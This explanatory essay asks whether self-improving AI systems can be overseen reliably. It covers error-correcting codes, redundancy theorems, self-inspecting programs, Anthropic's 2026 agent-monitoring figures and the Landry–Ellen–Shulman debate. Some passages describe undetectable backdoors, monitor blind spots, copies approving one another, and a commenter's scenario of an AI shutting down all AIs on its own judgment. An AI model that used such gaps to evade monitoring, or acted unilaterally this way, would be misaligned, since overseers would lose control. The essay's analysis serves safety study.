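# Recursive self-improvement and whether a more capable overseer still has failures it cannot detect

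## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves AI systems, including their ability to make further improvements. The next version, whether the system makes it by rewriting its own code or by training a new model, is called its successor. A successor can have faults that the earlier version lacked, so someone or something has to judge it before it takes over. According to one argument, even a more capable error corrector relies on parts it cannot inspect, so it can fail without noticing. This argument is a response to some people who work on AI, who expect a sufficiently capable system to find and correct every dangerous fault in itself and in whatever it builds.

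The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for self-improvement in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make." *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) pairs this passage with John von Neumann's remark that machines that build machines degenerate below a critical size, but above it each can build something more complex than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument as an induction. If a system AI0 can produce a slightly more capable AI1, and the step repeats, then after enough generations some AIn is superintelligent.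 This induction depends on gains in intelligence bringing proportionate gains in the ability to design the next system. It covers only capability and leaves open whether AIn keeps AI0's goals.

Plenty of software improves itself without doing so recursively. Yampolskiy's example is an optimising compiler run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more the gains stop. A recursively self-improving system would also have to improve its ability to make improvements. After several generations little of the original code might survive, so Yampolskiy doubted that "self" is the right word. He described the process as an attempt to create a different system that achieves the same goals. Whether the goals have stayed the same then needs checking, since the code no longer guarantees it. He called the process direct when the system makes all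 the changes and indirect when people take part. In 2015 he knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

### AI research by AI in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is in the loop (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 2026). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and reached AL5 in none of the areas measured. The company listed the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties with such measurements (Business Today, *Anthropic says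 Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, 2026).

Doing a share of the work is different from speeding it up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the threshold requires capabilities to be advancing, or the company to expect them to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI must plausibly be the reason. In September Anthropic found no sustained doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

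METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since put the figure higher, after about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's finding that scores on the company's capability index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. That same week Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

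METR discloses at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the estimate on trust. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the acceleration may hold only for "well-specified tasks", and METR's understanding was that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. In Yampolskiy's terms, this acceleration is the indirect kind of self-improvement. Experts at a July 2025 workshop, summarised in CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, disagreed about where it leads. Some thought a dramatic acceleration with extreme risks was possible, while others saw AI research tools as a mundane extension of existing software.

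### Why the overseer may itself be an AI

An overseer is any person, program or AI system that judges whether another system, or a changed version of itself, is acceptable. When people wrote the code, other people could read it. In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's share filing. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (2026) reports from the same filing that Claude also increasingly automates evaluations and safety audits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review had already become the constraint on Anthropic's pace by the middle of the year. A company in that position can slow down, review less, or hand some of the reviewing to machines.

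According to Anthropic's monitoring figures, about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. It blocked about one decision in 47,000, or some 21,000 that month. A separate system checks the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human, by Mint's account. So people look at one flagged transcript in 2,000, and automated systems select which one. If those systems systematically overlook some kind of misbehaviour, human reviewers will hardly ever see it.

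Volume is only part of the reason. A successor that surpasses its human overseers at AI research may make changes that they cannot evaluate however much time they have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that securing and monitoring AI systems matters more once they can fully build their successors. It describes a scenario in which human engineers move into oversight and verification, and warns that misalignment could keep "growing more frequent but less understood". Tom's Hardware quotes this passage in *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* (2026). OpenAI is working towards an AI researcher by March 2028 that could advance alignment as well as deep learning. Such a system would also take over part of the search for faults.

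### Where the argument comes from

An AI system is aligned, as the term is used here, when it does what its makers intended and keeps doing so as it changes. Forrest Landry, an independent researcher, has argued for years that no method can keep a sufficiently general AI aligned indefinitely. Remmelt Ellen, who organises research programmes in AI safety, has tried more than ten times to summarise Landry's notes for other readers, though he too was at first put off by the ambiguous prose and Landry's confidence. In the comments under Ellen's *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, he recalls that error correction entered the argument when a physicist insisted that "super good error correction code" would solve the whole problem, and Landry wrote an essay in reply.

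The physicist's confidence is understandable, because computers constantly rely on error-correcting algorithms, which detect departures from a reference and act to reverse them. A server, for example, keeps redundant copies of its data, so when a stray particle flips a bit in one copy, it can use the others to correct the error. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, had argued that error-correcting codes would let digital systems resist mutation far better than living things do. Ellen put this argument to Landry in a written exchange that he later published.

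Landry began by claiming that any procedure for aligning an AI will resemble "some sort of error correction algorithm". Ellen explained that an alignment method takes in signals, compares them with an internal reference, and sends out corrections. He counted interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, as the detecting half of this loop. Landry held that nobody can reject the resemblance and still believe in lasting alignment, and that anyone who tries must provide a counterexample. He argued that if alignment does resemble error correction, the general limits of error correction are also limits of alignment.

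That last step needs more justification. A thermostat, a proofreader and the code on a compact disc all detect and correct errors, but a theorem about compact discs applies to thermostats only if its proof uses only features they share. A looser resemblance is harder to deny, but fewer results carry over from one case to the other. Ellen's post omits the formal reasoning for brevity, so it does not supply such a proof.

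Landry and Ellen also make a much larger prediction, that general AI would eventually push conditions on Earth outside the range humans need to survive. Ellen's *Fundamental Controllability Limits* defines safety as conditions staying within that range, and "long term" as more than a thousand years in practice. A person can take the point about error correction seriously without accepting that prediction.

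A commenter on Ellen's post who works on alignment gives the clearest statement of the opposing hope. The commenter argues that, above some level of alignment, an intelligent AI recognises bad outcomes as bad and does its best to prevent them, if necessary by shutting down itself and every other AI, and that above some level of intelligence its best is good enough. On this view, developers need to reach both levels before anything irreversible happens. The first such system, AI₀, would then have a single task, to design a second system, AI₁, that "will definitely keep itself aligned" and has enough error-correcting code for its copies to suffer corruption "approximately 0 times until heat death". AI₀ could do this with limited knowledge of the world, before interacting with it. The commenter writes of AI₀'s ability to guide events that "whatever steering we can do as people, it can do way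 better".

The proposal is more careful than the physicist's remark, because AI₀ only has to get one design right. Ellen answered that it credits error-correcting code with a "magical quality". Redundant copies fix flipped bits, checksums catch garbled packets on a network, and virus signatures catch malicious programs, but each works on one layer of a computer, and an engineer can infer little from its success about errors in the layer above. In a neural network, even defining an error is hard. The inspecting program is also part of the system that needs inspecting, because it has to run while it inspects. When the system acquires new kinds of components, the inspector needs an upgrade to interpret them, which adds new components to the inspector.

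### The premises

Ellen's remark about upgrading the inspector is the core of the argument. Put into numbered steps, which are not Landry and Ellen's own, it runs as follows:

1. A self-improving system stays aligned only if something detects departures from what its makers intended and corrects them.
2. Whatever does the detecting and correcting works through components: code, learned parameters, memory, hardware.
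3. At any moment, some of these components lie outside the corrector's inspection.
4. Strengthening the corrector changes its components but still leaves some of them uninspected.
5. Therefore a corrector of any strength can fail without noticing.

Premise 2 needs no defence, since any corrector is a physical thing. The other three do.

The commenter under Ellen's post denies premise 1. On the "formal alignment" approach, researchers write down a goal in exact mathematical form and build a system that pursues it, so the system never needs correcting. Ellen replied that even this system must keep its beliefs about the world accurate, which takes detection and correction. This doesn't seem to answer the objection, which is about the system's goal, because a system can revise its beliefs constantly while its goal stays fixed. Self-improvement offers a better defence of the premise. AI₀ has to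 decide whether its design for AI₁ is right before it acts, and a single check made in advance is still a search for errors. Premise 1 therefore holds if it covers that sort of check, and AI₀ is then an overseer like any other.

The words "at any moment" make premise 3 easier to believe, because they allow for a corrector that inspects all its parts in turn, or for two correctors that inspect each other. The uninspected parts cause trouble only if they do damage before a corrector inspects them, or if no corrector can ever inspect them.

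The argument depends most on premise 4, and most of the difficulty with that premise comes from the word "some". The premise would be true even if a stronger corrector might leave only one component uninspected where a weaker one left a million.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone, because an uninspected part may work perfectly, and if it is faulty, the corrector may still detect the fault. For example, a bad memory chip that garbles every verdict will soon be noticed even if nobody inspects the chip. A failure goes unnoticed only when the fault leaves no trace in anything the corrector does examine. The argument needs a further premise that some faults leave no such trace. Landry and Ellen's general remarks about side effects too small to track make this premise plausible but don't prove it for every possible corrector.

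### Three claims that come apart

A blind spot is a class of errors that a given overseer cannot tell apart from correct behaviour. For example, suppose a spell-checker looks up each word in a dictionary, and someone typing a medicine leaflet writes "Patients should now take the tablets with alcohol" when they mean "not". The checker accepts the sentence because every word is in the dictionary.

The existence claim is that every overseer, even one far more capable than people, has at least one blind spot. The leaflet illustrates this for one crude checker. If the argument above succeeds, it establishes this claim but nothing stronger.

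The size claim is that greater capability does not shrink the blind spots enough to make self-improvement acceptably safe. A better, context-aware checker would probably catch "now", because leaflets rarely recommend alcohol, but it might still accept "two tablets" where the author meant "one". How often such errors occur and what rate readers of medicine leaflets should tolerate are both matters of measurement. Ellen argues that greater capability makes the problem worse, because the possible interactions between an AI's components and its surroundings grow at least exponentially with the number of components. He asserts this growth without deriving it, and the number of interactions is a poor guide to how many are dangerous.

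The catastrophe claim is that the remaining blind spots will, over time, lead to catastrophe. The leaflet does harm only if the pharmacist also misses the error, a patient follows the instruction, and the combination is dangerous. Anyone arguing that missed errors lead to catastrophe has to supply similar steps and show that errors build up across successors faster than anything removes them. A person can accept the existence claim and reject the other two, just as airline passengers know that aircraft inspectors can miss things but expect them to miss very little.

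Theorists have their most precise results for a narrower kind of overseer called a verifier, which accepts or rejects a stated claim about a system by a defined procedure. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it accepts every true one. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound. Often the claim comes with a certificate, which is evidence, such as a proof, that lets the verifier check the claim with little computation. The spell-checker is a sound verifier of the claim that every word in the leaflet appears in its dictionary. But the patient needs the instructions to be right, and the spell-checker doesn't check that. A second spell-checker with the same dictionary wouldn't help. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent checks fail at once because they share a flaw. The same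 could happen when an AI system appoints a copy of itself to review its work.

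## Does making an error corrector stronger remove the errors it cannot detect?

The physicist who answered Landry with "super good error correction code" was appealing to a field where this question has an exact answer. An error-correcting code adds extra bits, called check bits, to a message so that the receiver can tell when noise has altered it. For any such code, mathematicians can list every error the receiver cannot detect and work out how the list changes when the sender adds more check bits.

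### Counting the errors that escape

Richard Hamming devised a family of these codes in 1950 at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where an unreliable punched-card reader had frustrated him. His (7,4) code turns four message bits into seven by adding three check bits. Number the positions 1 to 7 and put the check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4. The sender sets them as follows:

- position 1, so that positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 hold an even number of ones
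- position 2, so that positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 do
- position 4, so that positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 do

The message 1011 becomes 0110011. Any seven-bit word that passes all three counts is a codeword, and there are 16 codewords, one for each possible message.

The receiver repeats the three counts. The pattern of passes and failures, called the syndrome, gives the position of any single-bit error. For example, if noise flips position 5, the counts for check bits 1 and 4 come out odd and the count for check bit 2 stays even. The receiver adds the numbers of the failed checks, 1 and 4, to get 5, and flips the bit at position 5 back.

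The correction fails when two bits flip. If noise flips positions 3 and 5, checks 2 and 4 fail, their sum is 6, and the receiver flips position 6, which was correct. The result is 0100101, a valid codeword for the message 0101. Three of the four message bits are now wrong, and repeating the counts would not reveal the error. If noise flips positions 3, 5 and 6 together, the receiver gets that same codeword directly, all three counts pass, and it detects no error.

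Noise can alter a seven-bit codeword in 127 ways. Fifteen of these error patterns turn one codeword into another, so the receiver cannot detect them. Seven are single-bit errors, which the receiver corrects. It detects the other 105, including all 21 double errors, but corrects them wrongly. A receiver that asks for the message again whenever it detects an error therefore misses only 15 patterns, while one that tries to correct every error it detects ends up with the wrong message in 120.

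The same count works for any linear code, meaning one in which adding two codewords bit by bit gives another codeword. With *k* message bits there are 2^*k* codewords, and the undetectable error patterns are the 2^*k* − 1 codewords other than the all-zero one. This number doesn't depend on *r*, the number of check bits. The receiver has to accept every codeword, since the sender might mean any of them, so it can't detect noise that turns one codeword into another. Only a code with a single possible message has no undetectable errors, and such a code conveys no information.

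Adding check bits does reduce the share of error patterns that are undetectable. With *k* data bits and *r* check bits, there are 2^(*k*+*r*) − 1 possible error patterns. The number of undetectable ones stays at 2^*k* − 1 as *r* grows, so their share is about 2^−*r*. That is roughly one in eight with three check bits and one in four billion with 32.

That share treats all patterns as equally likely, whereas real noise usually flips only a few bits. If each bit flips independently 1% of the time, a (7,4) word has an undetected error about seven times in a million, because at least three bits have to flip. Adding an eighth bit that makes the total number of ones even leaves 15 undetectable patterns, but each needs at least four flips, so the rate falls about fiftyfold.

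Every code that carries a message has errors it cannot detect, but a stronger code can make them less likely as long as errors are random. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay Shulman co-wrote on whether institutions run by AI could keep their goals for millions of years, cites an even more favourable result, the noisy-channel theorem. Under this theorem, a sender of sufficiently long messages can make the chance of error as small as desired while lengthening each message only by a constant factor.

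The formula covers only random errors. Someone who knows the rules of a code can deliberately choose an undetectable pattern, which will pass every time, however many check bits there are. Engineers guard against this with checks that depend on a secret key, which work as long as the key stays secret. Selection can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Ellen makes this point about interpretability: if developers remove every misaligned subsystem that their tools detect, only the undetected ones are left to grow. A successor's faults may include both random errors and errors that were selected, deliberately or not, because they escape detection.

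### Correctors with faulty parts

These examples assume that the receiver always counts correctly, but real receivers can miscount. The argument about overseers starts from the fact that every corrector relies on components that can fail.

An engineer runs three copies of a computer that gives a wrong yes-or-no answer 1% of the time, and adds a voter, a small circuit that outputs the majority answer but inverts it 0.1% of the time. If the copies fail independently, at least two are wrong in about 0.03% of cases. The voter's own mistakes bring the total error to about 0.130%, down from 1% for a single computer. With five copies the total falls to about 0.101%, and with seven it is barely above 0.100%. Adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.1%, because the voter still inverts the answer just as often.

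Von Neumann stated in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956) that no machine can be more reliable than its last component, because that component produces the output. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) later analysed triplicated computers with perfect voting circuits and then with imperfect ones. Triplicating the voters too lets the next stage outvote a faulty one, but the last stage still has to deliver a single answer.

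Von Neumann was more worried about long computations, in which small errors accumulate. His simplest example is a memory circuit that stores one bit by passing a pulse around a loop. If the circuit makes an error in 0.5% of cycles, it holds the right bit only 68% of the time after 100 cycles, and barely more than 50% of the time after 500.

Voting at every stage can stop this decay. If three copies each err with probability *η* and the voter errs with probability *ε*, the output errs with probability

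*η*′ = *ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

Repeatedly feeding *η*′ into the next stage shows where the error rate settles. When *ε* is below 1/6, the error rate settles at a value that is close to *ε* for small *ε*. For example, voters that err 8% of the time hold it at about 10%. When *ε* is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts to one half and the machine's output becomes worthless. Redundancy therefore works only when the component failure rate is below this threshold.

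The threshold for a working computer is stricter, because components that compute also combine the errors of their inputs. Von Neumann's first general construction needed components that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly tripled the hardware for each additional step. He noted that a calculation 160 steps deep would take more components than there are thought to be electrons in the universe.

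His second construction, multiplexing, needs far fewer components. It replaces each wire with a bundle of *N* wires carrying the same signal. If at least 93% of the wires are on, the bundle means yes; if at most 7% are on, it means no; and anything in between counts as a malfunction. A restoring stage follows each computing stage and pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. In the simplest version, majority votes among random triples of wires turn a bundle that is 90% on into one that is 97% on. Scrambling the wires then keeps their errors independent.

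The threshold for multiplexing is a component failure rate of 1.07%. With components that fail 0.5% of the time, bundles of 1,000 wires malfunction in about 3% of operations, bundles of 10,000 in a few out of every ten billion, and bundles of 20,000 in fewer than one in 10^18. Von Neumann calculated that a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes needed bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the machine about 1,600 times as reliable.

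Multiplexing gets below the error floor because the answer stays in a bundle. But when a laboratory decides whether to release a successor, something has to read the bundle and act on it, and the floor returns because that last part can itself fail. An engineer can at least make that part simple and test it heavily.

The design also doesn't have to find the faulty component, because the working wires outvote a bad one. This weakens the argument from uninspected parts, at least for random hardware faults, because a corrector can tolerate failures in components it never examines. Whether a system could inspect all of its parts is a separate question.

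Later work extended these guarantees. Gács (1986) notes that information stored anywhere in an unreliable machine decays, so it needs active maintenance, which requires massive parallelism. *AGI and Lock-in* cites von Neumann and the computer scientist Nicholas Pippenger for the result that keeping the overall error rate constant in a computation of *w* operations takes a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*. Going from a million operations to a trillion therefore only doubles the overhead per operation.

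Protecting stored data takes even fewer resources. Suppose each bit in a petabyte of data has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, and a perfect repair program compares the copies daily. Over a billion years, three copies would let through about two million wrong bits. With five copies, the chance of even one wrong bit would be roughly 1 in 10,000.

An entity that faces the same risk of destruction in every period is certain to be destroyed eventually, even if it keeps a fixed number of backups. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, showed that the number of copies only has to grow with the logarithm of time to give a non-zero chance of surviving indefinitely. For example, suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being destroyed per period, and the entity keeps at least 2 log₁₀ *t* copies in period *t*, replacing any losses. The chance of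 losing all of them in period *t* is then at most 1/*t*². An entity that starts this schedule with two copies in period 10 has at least a 90% chance of never losing them all, and it needs six copies by period 1,000.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these results assume that faults occur independently, and the results on computing also require that components fail rarely enough. Von Neumann assumed that every component fails with the same fixed probability, whatever its inputs and history, and he called this "an unrealistic assumption". Real components may fail more often on some inputs than on others, or as they age.

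Von Neumann also warned that errors can stop being independent if the wires are not scrambled. Scrambling matters most in circuits with feedback, where a component's output later returns as its own input. Without it, such a circuit can store a mistake and keep repeating it.

A shared flaw does similar damage in the voting example. Suppose a tenth of each copy's 1% error rate comes from a design fault shared by all copies. Voting cannot remove that 0.1%, even with a thousand copies and a perfect voter. Spreading the copies across several continents, as *AGI and Lock-in* proposes, protects them from an earthquake or a meteor but not from a bug they all contain. Finding out how far AI overseers share failings in this way requires experiments.

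The guarantees therefore cover faults in which a component departs from its specification. If the specification itself is wrong, copies that follow it correctly all produce the same wrong output, and the vote does not reveal the error.

### Shulman's fixed programs and Ellen's learning system

Shulman first made his case for error correction in a discussion of self-replicating space probes. He imagined probes that spread as fast as possible for billions of years and only then start creating happy lives. He argued that mutation was unlikely to erase the instruction to make that switch, because the instruction might add only a billionth to the data a probe already carries, and error correction would make a substantive mutation "many orders of magnitude" rarer than in living things.

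With such codes, the chance of mutation can be too small to matter, but it isn't zero, because some error patterns remain undetectable. One contributor to the online discussion *Nature abhors an immutable replicator usually* wrongly claims that it is "absolutely zero".

Remmelt Ellen objected that such codes can't work for an AI that keeps learning new code and whose interactions with its surroundings introduce errors that nothing can detect and correct. Shulman replied that Ellen overstated the role of the codes. He said they keep the same programs available to "evaluate things for eons", including later changes, but "don't cover all changes that could derive from learning". He thought a learning system's good or terrible properties might stay stable for other reasons, and Ellen asked him to name them.

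Ellen then expanded on his objection, arguing that a probe able to seed new civilisations would have to learn new ways of turning inputs into outputs. Its code would then differ from the original by design, so comparing it with stored copies couldn't distinguish learned changes from errors. He added that variants whose code changed freely might use resources better and outgrow those that kept the original code.

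*AGI and Lock-in* concedes that although digital error correction guarantees that data stay intact and programs run as written, it does not protect against changes that arise when a program runs correctly. If an AI's goals are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning new facts may shift them. The concepts used to state a goal may also change in meaning.

As a remedy for drift, the essay proposes that an institution store an early version of the AI and start it afresh to judge each unclear or high-stakes case. This judge has had no chance to drift, but it could do so while learning enough about a changed world to understand the case. The institution can therefore brief several copies in different ways and compare their verdicts. It can also reset working systems often, have less experienced versions supervise more experienced ones, and take majority votes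 to cancel drift that is effectively random. A very cautious institution could refuse to consider troubling inputs, or even halt philosophical and technological progress. According to the essay, these options make it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to.

This answers part of Ellen's objection. A learning system can store a fixed original, but it has no mechanical rule for sorting the differences between the original and the later version. Some of those differences are things the system has learned, unlike in a code, where every difference is an error. The original therefore has to judge them, and it may judge badly. Error correction can keep that judge unchanged for a billion years, but this preserves its blind spots along with its values. The essay also assumes that the AI's builders aligned it in the first place.

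### Errors from bits to goals

Ellen argues that the term "error" becomes more ambiguous at higher layers of a computer. The table extends his examples to goals and adds, for each layer, an error that its check would miss.

| Layer | What the check compares against | An error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored bits | Other copies of the same file | The same bit flipped in most copies |
| Network packets | A checksum from the sender | False data that the sender checksummed correctly |
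| Programs | Signatures of known malicious code | Malicious code that nobody has catalogued |
| Trained networks | Test results and researchers' reading of the internals | Behaviour that only untested inputs trigger |
| Goals | What the makers intended | A goal that fits the intention in every case examined so far |

The reference is a definite string of bits in the first two rows, but by the last row it is an intention that nobody has written down in full. The number of possible causes to search also grows. Ellen describes a combinatorial explosion of connections that a checker of neural networks would have to cover. His main example is the backdoor, where someone tampers with the training data so that a model behaves well until it receives a chosen input. He also cites research showing that an attacker who controls the random starting values of training can plant a backdoor that even an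 inspector with full access to the model's internals can't feasibly find.

The examples support Ellen's claim that success at one layer is little evidence of success at the layer above. A server can store a malicious program without a single wrong bit. But errors at the higher layers can still be detected. Programmers find bugs without a complete definition of "bug", and some cases are clear even when the boundary is vague. *AGI and Lock-in* makes this point with an AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction. The AI may not need to settle every borderline case as its makers would, as long as it stops all the egregious ones.

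Landry goes further than Ellen and calls it a category error to apply error correction to a self-modifying system at arbitrary levels of abstraction. He also doubts that Shulman's small instruction could govern a huge system optimised for something else, and compares it to one person trying to direct 100,000 people who are all shouting in an auditorium. The comparison correctly suggests that preserving an instruction is different from making a system obey it. But loudness is a poor model of control in a computer, where one line of code can stop a very large program. Whether the instruction has that kind of control depends on how the designers built the system.

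The two sides also disagree about how much an incomplete check is worth. Shulman called it "prima facie absurd" to deny that catching an AI in a plot against humanity would help prevent one. Ellen answered that detecting open plots matters little if AI ends up killing people by less direct routes. Shulman compared this to seeing no value in stopping a nuclear attack because the enemy might later find another weapon. Ellen replied that a doomsday device that is safe in some ways and lethal in others is still lethal. Ellen's position is sound if any missed failure is fatal, but the existence of a blind spot isn't enough to show that. Shulman's is sound if each improvement lowers the total risk, which might not happen if developers respond by building more dangerous systems, as Ellen expects.

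Shulman's argument is stronger on hardware and storage. Random corruption needn't threaten a fixed program over any period that people care about, even when the parts that correct errors are themselves unreliable. But Ellen and Landry are right that this guarantee doesn't extend to learning, so the physicist's remark doesn't solve the whole problem.

The theorems don't help Landry much. When faults are independent and rare enough, engineers can make errors as rare as they like with modest overhead, so the limits he wants to carry over from error correction to alignment are mild. If alignment resembled a code that closely, the size claim would be false. Landry and Ellen therefore need alignment to lack the definite reference and independent faults that make codes work. The argument from layers gives good reasons to think it lacks both, but then they can't draw their conclusion from coding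 theory. They would have to show directly that more capable overseers keep missing a learning system's errors, which these arguments don't do.

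## Can a system inspect all of its own parts?

Ellen argues more directly that greater capability won't close the gap, because monitoring code requires additional code and takes time. If he is right on both counts, a corrector will always have some components it doesn't inspect, as premise 3 of the argument says.

### Ellen's two arguments

The first argument starts from a single unit of code, such as one circuit in a neural network (a group of connected parameters that together do one job). When the circuit runs, it affects the circuits around it and the software and electronics underneath, which Ellen divides into more than a hundred layers. Even roughly estimating those effects takes many other circuits, each with side effects of its own, and tracking those takes still more circuits. Ellen concludes that it is "logically inconsistent" to claim that a system's parts could detect and correct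 all the side effects they cause. He allows that an AI could model large-scale regularities in the world, but he worries about the small effects such a model leaves out, because feedback can amplify a tiny change into a large one.

The second argument is that inspection takes time. Before an inspector can judge a new circuit, it has to measure or predict the circuit's effects and convert them to a common scale. Meanwhile the circuit is running, and its effects may spread beyond what the inspector can reverse.

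Ellen has three objections to pausing the code during the inspection. First, the inspector itself has to keep running. Second, if the system pauses only its new code, something must confirm that the rest really is unchanged, and that checker needs checking too. Third, the inspector can't simulate everything the new code would do without running it alongside the code it will connect to.

In the first argument, the number of monitors grows out of control only if each monitor watches a single unit. If each unit needed three monitors, and each of those needed three more, one unit would require almost 90,000 monitors after ten rounds. But one monitor can check many items in turn. A five-megabyte virus scanner can check a five-terabyte disk, including the file that holds the scanner.

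Two inspectors, A and B, can also take turns. A pauses while B reads it, then they swap, so together they cover every part without a third monitor. But if A is faulty and goes first, it may alter B before B's turn comes, and if both have the same flaw, each may approve the other. Taking turns also makes the inspection slower.

### Programs that read their own code

It may seem that no program could contain its own complete text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, gives a two-line counterexample in the language Python:

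```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

This program prints its own two lines exactly. The first line stores a template under the name *s*. The second fills the template's gap, marked %r, with a quoted copy of the template and prints the result. The \n produces a line break, and %% prints as a single %. The program uses the template once as instructions and once as text to copy, so the template doesn't need to contain a copy of itself.

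The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in the 1930s, now called the recursion theorem. For any program *A* that takes a program's text and another input *w*, there is a program *R* that, given only *w*, does what *A* would do with *R*'s own text and *w*. The first part of *R* only writes down the text of the rest. The rest then works out the first part's text, which is easy because the first part only writes down a known string, and joins the two texts. If *A* searches programs for faults, *R* searches its own complete code for faults.

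Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, also proves a double version, in which two programs with different jobs each obtain the full text of both programs. Two programs can therefore inspect each other without requiring an endless series of larger programs.

So premise 3 is false if it means that no program can read all of its own code. But an AI could read all of its parameters and still not know how it would respond to an unfamiliar request, and Rice's theorem rules out any general method that always answers such questions.

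The two-line program also shows how a self-description can go wrong. If someone adds a third line that deletes a file, the program still prints only its original two lines, because it builds its description from the template. Kleene's construction gives a program the text that its author designed, which may no longer match what is running. The program could find the third line by opening its own file, but it would then rely on the operating system to fetch the file, on memory to hold it and on the processor to read it. A fault in any of these could hide the evidence of itself. A second machine can inspect them later, but a system has to rely on them while it reads itself.

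Ellen asks for every physical effect of running the code to be tracked, which is much more than reading it. A reader can go through all eight trillion bits in a terabyte of code, but the physical effects of running it have no such limit, since they include heat, stray radio signals and whatever people do after seeing the output. Inspectors can establish that a lift is safe to ride without tracking all of its physical effects, because only a few of them can hurt anyone.

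Ellen would answer that small effects can grow. Engineers have largely prevented this inside computers, where each logic gate restores a slightly wrong voltage to a clean 0 or 1. Markets, ecosystems and human conversations have no such mechanism, so his concern is more reasonable there. But to establish that an overseer must track every effect, Ellen would still have to show that nobody could pick out the dangerous ones in advance.

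### Inspecting code before it acts

Inspection is slow by a computer's standards. Reading a terabyte of parameters at ten gigabytes a second takes 100 seconds, during which a three-gigahertz processor runs through 300 billion cycles. The delay matters if the code can act or change in the meantime.

Programmers face a small version of this problem when a program checks that a file is harmless and then opens it, because another program may swap the file between the two steps. The usual fix is to make a private copy, check it and open that same copy. Developers can likewise freeze a successor's parameters, inspect them and release exactly that version. Anthropic's monitor applies the same principle to single actions by screening each one before the agent carries it out.

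This weakens two of Ellen's replies. The inspector does have to run, but it can be an older program that someone examined before starting it. Confirming that it hasn't changed is a storage problem, which redundant copies handle very well.

His third reply is stronger. Some behaviour appears only when new code interacts with real users and other systems, which a test environment can only approximate. A successor that continues to learn after release, or keeps notes that influence its later decisions, will also come to differ from the version that developers inspected. Developers can limit such learning, which makes the system less useful, or inspect the system again at intervals. Those inspections must be frequent enough to find a fault before it does harm, so weekly inspections may be enough for a fault that takes a month to do harm but not for one that takes an hour.

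### Predicting and measuring oneself

A system can try to find out what it will do by running itself. Fenner sets students a puzzle about a program whose only instruction is to run itself on the same input. This program never finishes, because each run starts another. More sophisticated methods of self-prediction also have limits, some of which no amount of computing power can remove.

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that a machine can't fully predict its own future, even in a world of deterministic classical physics. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, divides Popper's argument into a physical obstacle and a logical one based on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. On Popper's account, once a system learns about its predictor, its behaviour depends on what the predictor does, so the predictor has to predict itself too.

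Later philosophers found a simpler argument. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red and a green light that does the opposite of any prediction it receives. Now build the predictor into the box:

1. Give the machine full knowledge of its own design and surroundings, and as much computing power as it can use.
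2. Require it to announce at 11:59 which light it will show at noon.
3. Wire the announcement to the lights, so that "green" turns on the red light and "red" turns on the green one.
4. If the machine announces "green", the red light comes on and the announcement is wrong. If it announces "red", the green light comes on and the announcement is wrong again.
5. Step 4 doesn't depend on what the machine knows or how fast it computes, so a better predictor would fail in the same way.

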